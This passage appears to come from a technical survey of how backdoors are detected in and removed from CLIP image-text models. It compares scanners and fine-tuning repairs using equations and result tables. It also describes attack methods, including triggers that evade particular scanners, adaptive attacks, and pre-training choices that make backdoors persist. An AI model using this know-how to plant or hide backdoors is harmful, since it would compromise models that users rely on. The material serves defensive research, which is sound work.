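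An attacker can evade DECREE more easily by choosing another kind of trigger. A picture spread over the whole image at 20% opacity has a relative size of 0.2, twice the threshold, although a person might barely notice it. CTRL, the attack that strengthens certain frequencies across an image, evaded DECREE with a recovered trigger size of about 0.23.

Feng and colleagues treat image-wide triggers as a minor threat to encoders. When they used BadEncoder's method to plant WaNet in a CIFAR-10 encoder, its ASR was only 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Later CLIP experiments by Huang and colleagues contradict this view, at least for poisoned training data, because WaNet reached an ASR of 84% on ResNet-50.

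### Scanning one cluster at a time

DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor, the attack that PatchSearch filters out. In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker pastes a patch onto unlabelled photos from one category, and training on them doesn't force a patched dog and a patched truck to have the same embedding. Feng and colleagues attributed the miss to the attack's weakness, since its ASR was below 10% in their test. Weakness can't fully explain why SSL-Backdoor is hard to detect in general, because other researchers have planted stronger versions.

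*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces a scanner for both SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. SSL-Backdoor had an attack success rate of 32% to 48% in the paper's encoders. The paper reports that DECREE's accuracy on the two attacks was about 50%, no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse and ABS, applied to a downstream classifier, both missed CTRL even when the classifier had a label for the target class.

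Like PatchSearch, SSL-Cleanse uses clusters of embeddings in place of labels. For each cluster, it searches for two patterns that make images from other clusters resemble images in that cluster. It penalizes the area of one pattern, to find patches, and the total strength of the other, to find faint image-wide triggers like CTRL's. SSL-Cleanse then applies the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse and reports a backdoor if any cluster has an unusually small pattern of either kind.

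Detection accuracy depends heavily on the number of clusters. A standard method for choosing this number gave 20 for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, probably because the scores it compares are noisy. Zheng and colleagues averaged neighboring scores before choosing and got 100, which raised detection accuracy by 30 percentage points, to 80%.

SSL-Cleanse correctly classified 81.3% of 1,200 small ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored. It found 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones. It flagged 9% of the clean encoders on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet-100. The difference may be partly because ImageNet-100 has more clusters, and each one gives a clean encoder another chance to produce an outlier. A web dataset would need far more clusters than ImageNet-100.

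### Clean encoders with a backdoored prompt

A scan of the encoders will miss a backdoor in another part of the model. This can happen with prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words around a class name ("a photo of a") with learned vectors. In a version called CoCoOp, a small network called the meta-net uses each image's embedding to produce vectors suited to that image. Training changes only the learned vectors and the meta-net, so both encoders stay exactly as originally released.

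In the prompt-learning attack by Bai, Gao and colleagues, a company with little computing power sends its images to a training service and gets back a prompt-tuned CLIP model whose meta-net has been trained to respond to a faint trigger. The trigger hardly moves the image's embedding, but it changes the meta-net's output, which shifts the class text embeddings so that the target class's embedding is closest to the image's.

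Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, scan the delivered classifier as a whole. Its users know which classes it has to recognize, so here a search through a list of possible targets makes sense. For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes unrelated images come out as $c$. Write $\ell_c(x)$ for the similarity between image $x$ and the text embedding of class $c$. The search minimizes

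$$
-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

over a set $D$ of 1,000 unlabelled images from none of the candidate classes. The expression in brackets is the margin by which $c$ beats its strongest rival. If an image has a similarity of 0.22 to "stop sign" and 0.30 to its best match, the margin for "stop sign" is −0.08, and the pattern has to push it above zero. No pixel value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which keeps the pattern nearly invisible but allows it to cover the whole image.

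The search takes only 32 steps per class. In a backdoored model, this is enough to find the shortcut to the target class, while the patterns found for other classes have little effect. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the pattern for the target class worked on 95% of test images in a model backdoored with the attack by Bai and colleagues, and on 7.5% in a clean model. CLIP-Inspector scores each class by how often its pattern works and how low the loss gets, both relative to the other classes. If one class stands out far enough, CLIP-Inspector reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

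Jindal and colleagues tested one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The attacks were the one by Bai and colleagues and versions of the blended trigger, WaNet and SIBA, which puts a faint trigger on a small share of the pixels. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. In another model, backdoored with WaNet on satellite images, it seems to have flagged the wrong class.

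On the same models, CLIP-Inspector had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for Pixel Backdoor, an older scanner for classifiers, and 0.50 for Neural Cleanse. CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged three of the roughly 2,200 classes, Pixel Backdoor flagged 55 and Neural Cleanse flagged 140. Both older methods look for triggers that change few pixels. Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked on over 99% of images whether or not the model had a backdoor.

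One false alarm in ten clean models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so the test doesn't give a useful false-alarm rate. All three of the test's errors occurred on datasets whose classes CLIP separates poorly: aircraft models, textures and satellite images. On these datasets, a small perturbation can change the label even without a backdoor, so a real one is harder to detect. The test also limited each search to at most 50 candidate classes and always included the target among them. A 50-class scan took just under an hour on a fast GPU, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take most of a day.

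Jindal and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. After planting the trigger, they trained the model to give the correct label whenever the trigger was slightly wrong, so that an approximate reconstruction would fail. This lowered the attack's own ASR from 99% to 64% on the classes used in training. They count eight of the ten adaptive backdoors as found, excluding one because its reconstructed trigger worked on less than half the images. The reconstructed trigger for the texture dataset worked on only 32%, so by the same rule they should have excluded that one too, leaving seven.

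The same method can find a backdoor in the image encoder if the defender's class list contains the target. CLIP-Inspector identified the target in all three encoders that Jindal and colleagues poisoned with blended patterns.

### Triggers hidden in text

Text encoders can have backdoors too. An attacker might train one so that any sentence containing a certain rare word gets the embedding of "cat". An image generator that uses the encoder would then draw cats regardless of the rest of the sentence, and a search engine that uses it would return pictures of cats.

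DECREE can't search for a text trigger because it works by changing pixel values gradually, and words can't be changed gradually. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ possible triggers of length $k$.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a method designed for text encoders that avoids this by searching the vector space in which the model represents tokens. It inserts a vector $v$ at the start of ordinary sentences and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent to reproduce the trigger's effect. The resulting vector need not match any real word.

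AMDET recognizes that effect by a property that Wang and colleagues call feature assimilation. A text encoder computes an embedding for every token in a sentence, using a mechanism called attention to draw information from the other tokens. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the sentence. In the backdoored encoders that Wang and colleagues examined, it shifted to the trigger, which overrode the meaning of the other words. The token embeddings in a triggered sentence therefore became much alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8.

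AMDET searches for a vector that minimizes

$$
-A(v)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(P),g(P\oplus v)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(P\oplus v),g_0(P\oplus v)\big)
$$

over 4,000 sentences $P$. Here $g$ is the suspect encoder, $g_0$ is an encoder the defender trusts, and $P\oplus v$ is the sentence with the vector inserted. $A(v)$ measures how similar the token embeddings are to one another, so the first term rewards assimilation. The second rewards a change in the meaning of the sentence. The third rewards disagreement with the trusted encoder, since a planted trigger should have no special effect there.

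Wang and colleagues say AMDET needs no prior knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target, but it does need a trusted encoder, which is a strong assumption. They use the official CLIP model or an earlier version of the suspect model, and assume it is clean. When they dropped the third term, AMDET found none of the backdoored models. AMDET can therefore check a copy of CLIP for tampering, but probably can't check the original release for a backdoor, because if $g$ and $g_0$ are the same model, the third term is always 1 and doesn't guide the search.

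### Telling planted backdoors from natural ones

Wang and colleagues' search of OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder found a vector that behaved like a trigger. When they inserted it into various prompts for an image generator, the generator produced almost the same picture each time. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this behavior. Wang and colleagues compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that cause a network to make errors on most inputs. The birthday-cake pattern in models trained on CC3M and CC12M is a similar case for images. A scanner that treats any such vector or pattern as proof of an attack will flag clean models as backdoored.

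AMDET tries to distinguish the two by the shape of the loss around the vector $v$ it has found. It moves short distances from $v$ in two perpendicular directions, one of them the direction of steepest descent, and records the loss on a grid. At each point inside the grid, it computes the Hessian, a 2-by-2 matrix of second derivatives that describes how the surface curves. If both eigenvalues are positive, the surface curves upward in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. For example, all the eigenvalues are positive for the surface $a^2+b^2$, but only half are for $a^2-b^2$, a saddle that curves upward in one direction and downward in the other.

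The surface was usually smooth and bowl-shaped in the backdoored models, while it was lopsided and irregular in clean models. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the eigenvalues are positive, token similarity is above 0.8 in 99% of the test sentences, and the similarity between the original and altered sentence is negative in 95% of them.

Wang and colleagues reason that the planted feature lies at a minimum of the loss because the attacker's training optimized it directly, while nobody optimized the natural feature. This argument is not fully convincing, because AMDET's search minimizes the same loss in both cases and should end near a minimum in a clean model too. The evidence for the test is therefore mainly empirical.

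That evidence comes from 1,800 backdoored text encoders, with triggers 1 to 15 tokens long, and 1,800 clean encoders that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary captions. They tested CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss). The false-alarm rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored models in each row.

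| Text encoder | Target | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 92% | 13% |
| CLIP | image | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | text | 98% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | image | 95% | 13% |
| SigLIP | text | 80% | 0% |
| SigLIP | image | 79% | 0% |

The curvature test does not remove all the natural backdoors in CLIP. In a follow-up experiment on CLIP, AMDET's accuracy depended on the threshold. At the usual 80%, AMDET found 97% of the backdoored models, but only 76% of the models it flagged were backdoored, compared with 87% in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With the threshold lowered to 60%, AMDET found every backdoored model, but only 63% of those it flagged were backdoored. Raising the threshold to 90% increased that share to 78%, but AMDET then missed a tenth of the backdoored models.

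When an attacker penalized assimilation during training, AMDET still found 96% to 97% of the backdoors, whose attack success rate stayed above 97%. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the penalty reduced the assimilation in triggered sentences, so the attack may have failed to change the property that AMDET measures. An attacker might also target the curvature test, which the researchers did not try.

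### What an alarm is worth

A natural backdoor is a false alarm if the user is checking whether the publisher tampered with the model. If the user is checking whether strangers can manipulate the model, a natural trigger that someone can print on a sticker is a real weakness, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can find it with the same search. The vector AMDET found in the official CLIP model is less worrying, because an attacker who can only type text may have no word that produces it.

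If most published models are clean, even a modest false-alarm rate is a problem for users who want to detect tampering. Nobody knows how common backdoored models are. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that one model in 100 is backdoored and that each scanner performs as well as it did in its own tests.

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that would be correct |
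|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 99% | 2% | 36% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 75% | 12% | 6% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| AMDET | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The scanners were tested on different models and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. DECREE had the easiest task, detecting strong patch backdoors, and would do much worse against the attacks in the SSL-Cleanse tests. Still, at this rate, most alarms from any of the four scanners would be false.

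The recovered trigger can serve as a second check. Feng and colleagues found that the patterns DECREE recovered from backdoored encoders clustered toward the corner where the patch had been planted, while those from clean encoders were scattered over the whole image. A person can therefore dismiss some false alarms by looking at the pattern. The check is not conclusive, because a natural backdoor might also produce a compact, recognizable pattern, and a planted trigger that covers the whole image would not.

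## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data

Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model can try to repair it by fine-tuning it on trusted image-caption pairs. They don't need to know the trigger or the target. The aim is to remove the backdoor but keep everything else the model has learned, with far less compute than training a new model would take.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

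The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean pairs with the normal CLIP loss. A backdoored model already matches an ordinary truck photo with its caption about as well as a clean model does, so training on these pairs changes it little. None of the clean photos contains the trigger patch, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model embeds a photo of a truck with the patch on it, and the link between the patch and the banana captions can survive intact.

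In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.05% of the data), then fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs. The attack success rate (ASR) of a patch trigger fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Plain fine-tuning works against some backdoors. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it again on 500,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.6% for WaNet and from 80% to 8% for SIG, but a patch still worked on 62% of images and BadCLIP on 96%. The backdoors were planted in a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate, which may make them easier to remove than backdoors learned over 64 epochs of training from scratch. The clean fine-tuning also took five times as many training steps as that of Bansal and colleagues.

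Labelled images are more effective. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos, the ASR fell to 0.2% or less for all four attacks they tried. The result is a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the method suits a user with one task and labelled data for it. Someone who wants CLIP for search or zero-shot classification needs a repair that keeps images and captions matched.

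### Training each encoder on its own

CleanCLIP keeps the CLIP loss and adds a self-supervised loss, which compares images only with images and captions only with captions. Write $\tilde z^x_j$ for the embedding of an altered copy of image $j$, and $\tilde z^t_j$ for that of an altered copy of its caption. The added loss is

$$
L_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,\tilde z^x_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,\tilde z^x_k)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^t_j,\tilde z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^t_j,\tilde z^t_k)/\tau)}\right]
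$$

and the model trains on $\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{SS}}$, with both weights normally set to 1. The images go through AutoAugment, a set of strong distortions, and the captions through EDA, which makes small random edits to their words.

Bansal and colleagues reason that a backdoor depends on the trigger and the target caption appearing together, so training each encoder independently should weaken the link between them. The clean images contain no triggers, so the effect must be indirect. The image encoder has to use a photo's overall content to recognize a badly distorted copy of it, which probably makes it harder for one pattern to override the rest of the image.

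Their measurements with a blended trigger fit this account. The average similarity between a photo and its triggered copy was only 0.19 in the backdoored model. It rose to 0.72 after CleanCLIP, close to the 0.80 in a model trained without poisoned data.

The table gives CA and ASR in percent for the models trained on CC3M, all repaired with 100,000 clean pairs.

| Attack | No defense: CA / ASR | CLIP loss only | Self-supervised loss only | CleanCLIP (both) |
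|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 99.8 | 13.1 / 0.9 | 18.1 / 10.5 |
| Blended | 18.3 / 99.5 | 17.8 / 99.0 | 11.1 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.8 / 99.2 | 17.9 / 98.0 | 12.8 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.1 |
| Patch, clean-label | 19.3 / 83.6 | 18.4 / 70.1 | 13.4 / 0.9 | 19.0 / 11.1 |

Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone removes the backdoor almost completely, but it also makes the model worse at matching images with captions and lowers its accuracy by about a third. Adding the CLIP loss preserves accuracy but leaves a weak backdoor, with an attack success rate of 10%, about 100 times the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

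Removing a patch backdoor takes more clean data than removing the other triggers. CleanCLIP lowered the patch's attack success rate only to 53% with 10,000 clean image-caption pairs, and to 50% with 50,000. With 10,000 pairs, it lowered the rate to 6% for the blended trigger and 0.2% for WaNet. The source of the data also matters. When Bansal and colleagues repaired the same models with captioned images from MSCOCO instead of CC3M, clean accuracy fell to about 15% and the patch still worked on 29% of images.

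The CleanCLIP paper also tested a stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP, after backdooring it by fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate with a patch trigger was 94.6%. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs reduced this to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

### Captions that are almost right

BadCLIP's backdoor is harder to remove with CleanCLIP. According to Xun and colleagues, CleanCLIP breaks up the separate cluster that triggered images usually form, but BadCLIP's trigger moves images into the region that real pictures of bananas, the target class, occupy. The model relies on this region to recognize bananas, and small edits to the captions don't change their meaning enough to disturb that region.

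CleanerCLIP (first released as TA-Cleaner) adds captions with a changed meaning. In each epoch it picks a small random sample of the clean pairs and uses a parser to reduce each caption to its subject, verb and object, with their adjectives. From "a brown dog chases a red ball across the lawn" it would make the positive caption "brown dog chases red ball". It then replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with random words to make a counterfactual caption, such as "brown dog chases red piano". The replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms compiled with ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet.

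CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with another contrastive loss that trains the model to match an image to its positive caption rather than to counterfactual captions made by randomly replacing words. The defender doesn't know which words the attacker used, so these replacements are meant to disturb the text embeddings broadly enough to break the link between the trigger and the target.

Xun and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, using 500,000 clean image-text pairs. The SSBA attack in the table computes a different faint trigger for each image. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

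| Attack | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 40.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| SIG | 80.1% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 50.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% |

Clean accuracy was 58% to 60% before the repair, 52% to 55% after CleanCLIP and 51% to 55% after CleanerCLIP, so the new captions lower accuracy only slightly further. They help mainly against BadCLIP and hardly at all against the blended trigger. Even after CleanerCLIP, the target was among the ten closest classes for 47% of images with the blended trigger, which would matter in a search engine because it returns several results.

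The test may overstate how well all three repairs work, because the attack and the defense seem to have used the same 500,000 pairs. The clean data could then have included the original versions of the images the attacker altered, with their correct captions, which a real defender would be unlikely to have. Xun and colleagues also generated new captions for 3,000 pairs per epoch against BadCLIP but only 1,000 against the other attacks, a choice that required knowing the attack. This is a smaller problem, because a defender could use 3,000 pairs every time. Going from 50 pairs to 3,000 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

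### Triggers that augmentation does not cover

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) argue in *Perturb and Recover* that CleanCLIP works only against triggers that resemble the distortions it trains with. The standard patch and blended triggers in their tests are random noise, which they replaced with simple structured patterns: one-pixel colored stripes, low-contrast triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red. On a ResNet-50 CLIP model, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate to 14.5% for a noise patch but only to 62.3% for a striped patch.

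Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set of distortions reduced the ASR of a blended stripe pattern from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the watermark's only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP can thus remove a trigger the defender has anticipated, but the attacker can choose from endless patterns.

### Pushing the embeddings away from the poisoned model

Their own method, PAR (short for perturb and recover), makes no attempt to imitate triggers. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains the repaired model to give every clean image and caption an embedding far from the old one, while the CLIP loss keeps images matched with their captions. Write $\hat z^x_j$ for the frozen model's embedding of image $j$. The average squared distance from the old embeddings is

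$$
S^x=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert z^x_j-\hat z^x_j\rVert^2
$$

with $S^t$ defined in the same way for captions, and the loss is

$$
L_{\text{PAR}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{1}[S^x\le\theta]\,S^x+\mathbb{1}[S^t\le\theta]\,S^t\Big).
$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. While a distance is below the threshold $\theta$, training increases it. Once both distances exceed $\theta$, only the CLIP loss remains, and the model recovers its accuracy. If a distance falls below $\theta$ on a later batch, training increases it again.

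All embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for orthogonal ones and 4 for opposite ones. Singh and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08 between an image's new embedding and its old one. The repaired model therefore represents images quite differently, and users would have to rebuild any linear probe or search index based on the old embeddings.

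The loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If training reversed the sign of every embedding, for images and captions alike, the distance would rise to its maximum of 4, but every similarity between image and caption would stay the same, and a patched truck would still match "banana". Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough perturbation destroys the backdoor, so the case for PAR depends on experiments.

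In most of those experiments they backdoored OpenAI's CLIP models by fine-tuning them on 400,000 CC3M pairs plus 2,000 poisoned ones, then cleaned them with 250,000 other pairs from CC3M. These are the ASRs in zero-shot classification:

| Trigger | ResNet-50: no defense | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: no defense | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
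| Patch, stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended, noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended, stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended, triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended, text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
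| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

Both methods lowered clean accuracy from 57–60% to 53–56%. PAR was at least as good as CleanCLIP in every row, but a striped patch still worked on about half the images or slightly fewer. On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor, while CleanCLIP left an ASR of 84.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.8%.

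PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule and data augmentation as well as its loss. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, its ASR against blended stripes rose from 0.1% to 25.4%, although clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher. PAR also adds Gaussian noise to its training images and cuts out small patches. Without the noise, the ASR against blended stripes was 18.7%.

A defender may not have 250,000 trustworthy image-caption pairs. Singh and colleagues therefore tried SynthCLIP, a dataset that pairs captions with images generated from them, on the two ViT-B/32 models that PAR had cleaned least well.

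| Clean data for PAR | Patch, stripes: CA | ASR | Blended, text: CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 49.5% | 5.9% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 49.3% | 5.2% |

Fine-tuning on the synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning on real data, but it also reduced accuracy more. Accuracy had been above 59% before cleaning. Caption retrieval on MSCOCO barely declined. The synthetic pairs may have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further partly because they changed the model more, since real and synthetic data gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and ASR on ResNet-50.

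Synthetic data at least avoids the risk that the attacker has also poisoned the repair set. When Singh and colleagues put 50 poisoned images among the 250,000 real pairs, PAR reduced the attack success rate of blended stripes to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when all pairs were clean.

An adaptive attack planted the backdoor again in a model that PAR had cleaned, and PAR was then applied a second time. This could in theory have moved the model back toward its first backdoored state, but the ASR fell to 0.1% again. The attack was not designed to make the backdoor survive a large movement of the embeddings, so an attack that was might do better.

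PAR costs accuracy even when there is nothing to remove. On an untampered ResNet-50 CLIP model, it lowered zero-shot accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%.

### When pre-training already used the same loss

All the CleanCLIP results above come from models that learned the backdoor with the ordinary CLIP loss. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models with and without an added self-supervised loss of the kind CleanCLIP uses. They used CC3M and 6 million pairs from CC12M, put a noise patch on 0.05% of the images, and got an ASR above 99% every time. They then ran CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and recorded the best clean accuracy among models whose ASR fell to 5% or less.

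| Training data | Pre-training loss | CA before cleaning | CA after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | CLIP | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| 3 million pairs | CLIP + self-supervised | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP + self-supervised | 23.9% | 13.1% |

When the model had been trained with the ordinary loss alone, fine-tuning removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy. With the added loss, the larger model lost 45% of its accuracy before the backdoor was gone, even though Verma and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates. The pattern was similar when they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP. Removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 17% if the attack had used the ordinary loss alone and by 33% if it had used both losses.

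A likely reason is that fine-tuning with CleanCLIP's added loss changes little in a model already trained with it, because that model already has a low value on both losses while keeping the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues' results support this. When they trained on poisoned data with both losses from the start, the patch still reached an ASR of 91%. Verma and colleagues also used different batch sizes for the two kinds of model they compared (256 and 128), so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

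Users often can't find out how a publisher trained a model, and several successors to CLIP, such as SLIP and DeCLIP, include self-supervised losses because these improve accuracy. An attacker who publishes a model can choose such a loss deliberately, and the better accuracy may attract more users. A user who doesn't know the training recipe can't assume that CleanCLIP will work as well as it did in its original tests. PAR has no self-supervised loss and might avoid the problem, but Singh and colleagues poisoned their models with the ordinary CLIP loss, so their results don't show whether it does.

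### Choosing settings without seeing the backdoor

Verma and colleagues measured the ASR after every epoch, so they could pick the best model. A real defender doesn't have the trigger and can measure only clean accuracy, which is a poor guide to the ASR. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the eight ResNet-50 models all had a clean accuracy between 52.9% and 53.8% after CleanCLIP, but their ASRs ranged from 0% to 62%.

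Results also depend heavily on the learning rate. Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP for five epochs on the model with the striped patch:

| Learning rate | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

They conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by damaging the model, and that its added loss contributes nothing. As further evidence, they raised the weight of the added loss as high as 1,000, and the ASR barely changed. The conclusion seems right for stripes but not for every trigger. For the patch that Bansal and colleagues used, the ASR was 99.8% without the added loss and 10.5% with it.

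Stopping fine-tuning as soon as clean accuracy started to fall would have left the backdoor working here, because the attack success rate (ASR) was still 89% after clean accuracy had dropped by two points. This stopping rule would be even worse for a model pre-trained with a self-supervised loss, which loses the backdoor only after a large drop in accuracy.

A defense's settings can also change how well it does in a comparison. On the ResNet-50 model released with BadCLIP, that paper's settings for CleanCLIP gave a clean accuracy of 54.0% and an ASR of 89.6%. Singh and colleagues changed the settings and got a clean accuracy of 53.8% and an ASR of 40.1% on the same model. The clean accuracies alone would have given no reason to prefer the second result.

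A more practical approach is to tune the settings on a backdoor that the defender knows. Singh and colleagues chose the settings for both CleanCLIP and PAR on one ResNet-50 model with a striped patch, then reused them for the other triggers and, with small adjustments, for other encoders. A defender could similarly plant several triggers in copies of the suspect model, set a limit on lost accuracy, and apply to the original whichever settings best clean the copies within that limit. It makes sense to include difficult triggers, since settings that remove noise patches may not remove stripes.

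The unknown backdoor may not respond like the planted ones, particularly if the model learned it during pre-training and the copies learned theirs in a short fine-tuning run. In one such test, PAR's settings carried over well, reducing a blended trigger's ASR from 91.3% to 0% in a model that had learned the backdoor from scratch, though that model's clean accuracy was only 6%. On ViT-B/32, the same settings left an ASR of 50% for a striped patch, the kind of trigger on which Singh and colleagues had tuned them.

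## Removing a backdoor after finding its target or trigger

A defender who finds the backdoor's target, and then a pattern that activates the backdoor, can train the model against that pattern and measure whether it still works, which isn't possible when fine-tuning on clean data alone.

### Finding the target with one perturbation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, repair a downloaded CLIP model without its training data and without knowing the target. They start with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that misleads the model on most images. Write $f$ for the image encoder, $g(t_k)$ for the text embedding of class $k$, and $y$ for the correct class of image $x$. The search looks for the pattern $r$ that maximizes the average over clean images of

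$$
\max_{k\neq y}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+r),g(t_k)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+r),g(t_y)\big).
$$

The first term is the image's similarity to the closest wrong class, and the second is its similarity to the right one. The formula doesn't favor any particular wrong class, so a truck photo could be classified as a bus or a banana. But the same pattern has to work on every image, and a backdoor makes such a pattern easier to find because the attacker has trained the model to ignore the rest of the picture when one pattern is present. The search therefore tends to push images toward the attacker's target.

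InverTune classifies the images with and without the perturbation and assumes the target is the class whose share of the predictions rises most. Sun and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP after planting a BadCLIP backdoor with the target "mushroom". Of 50,000 ImageNet images, the model labelled 6 as mushrooms without the perturbation and 48,623 with it. The table shows the three classes whose shares rose most. The last column gives the ASR after the rest of the repair if the defender treats that class as the target.

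| Class | Change in share of predictions | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom (the real target) | +97.23 points | 0.49% |
| agaric | +2.13 points | 0.97% |
| maillot | 0.00 points | 49.38% |

An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so a defender who chose it would still remove the backdoor. Choosing the third-ranked candidate, "swimsuit", would leave the trigger working on half the images, and a random choice, "bee", left it working on 79%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the same problem with unlearning, where removing the wrong class leaves the ASR intact. Its method unlearns several candidates in turn and keeps the one whose removal stops the attack.

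The target also came first for the other five attacks that Sun and colleagues tried, but by smaller margins.

| Attack | Rise for the target | Next class | Its rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.2 points | agaric | 2.1 points |
| Blended | 61.1 | doormat | 4.8 |
| Patch | 39.9 | echidna | 23.3 |
| SIG | 37.4 | agaric | 17.6 |
| WaNet | 26.4 | agaric | 26.0 |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | pillow | 0.6 |

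For WaNet, the top two classes differed by fewer than 200 of the 50,000 images, so another run might have put agaric first. That would probably have done little harm, given the result for agaric under BadCLIP.

### Recovering a working trigger

After identifying a suspected target, InverTune searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimize a weighted sum of four losses. It computes the altered image $x'$ with the same formula as DECREE and Neural Cleanse. In these losses, $t^*$ is the text for the suspected target, and SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two images look.

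$$
\begin{aligned}
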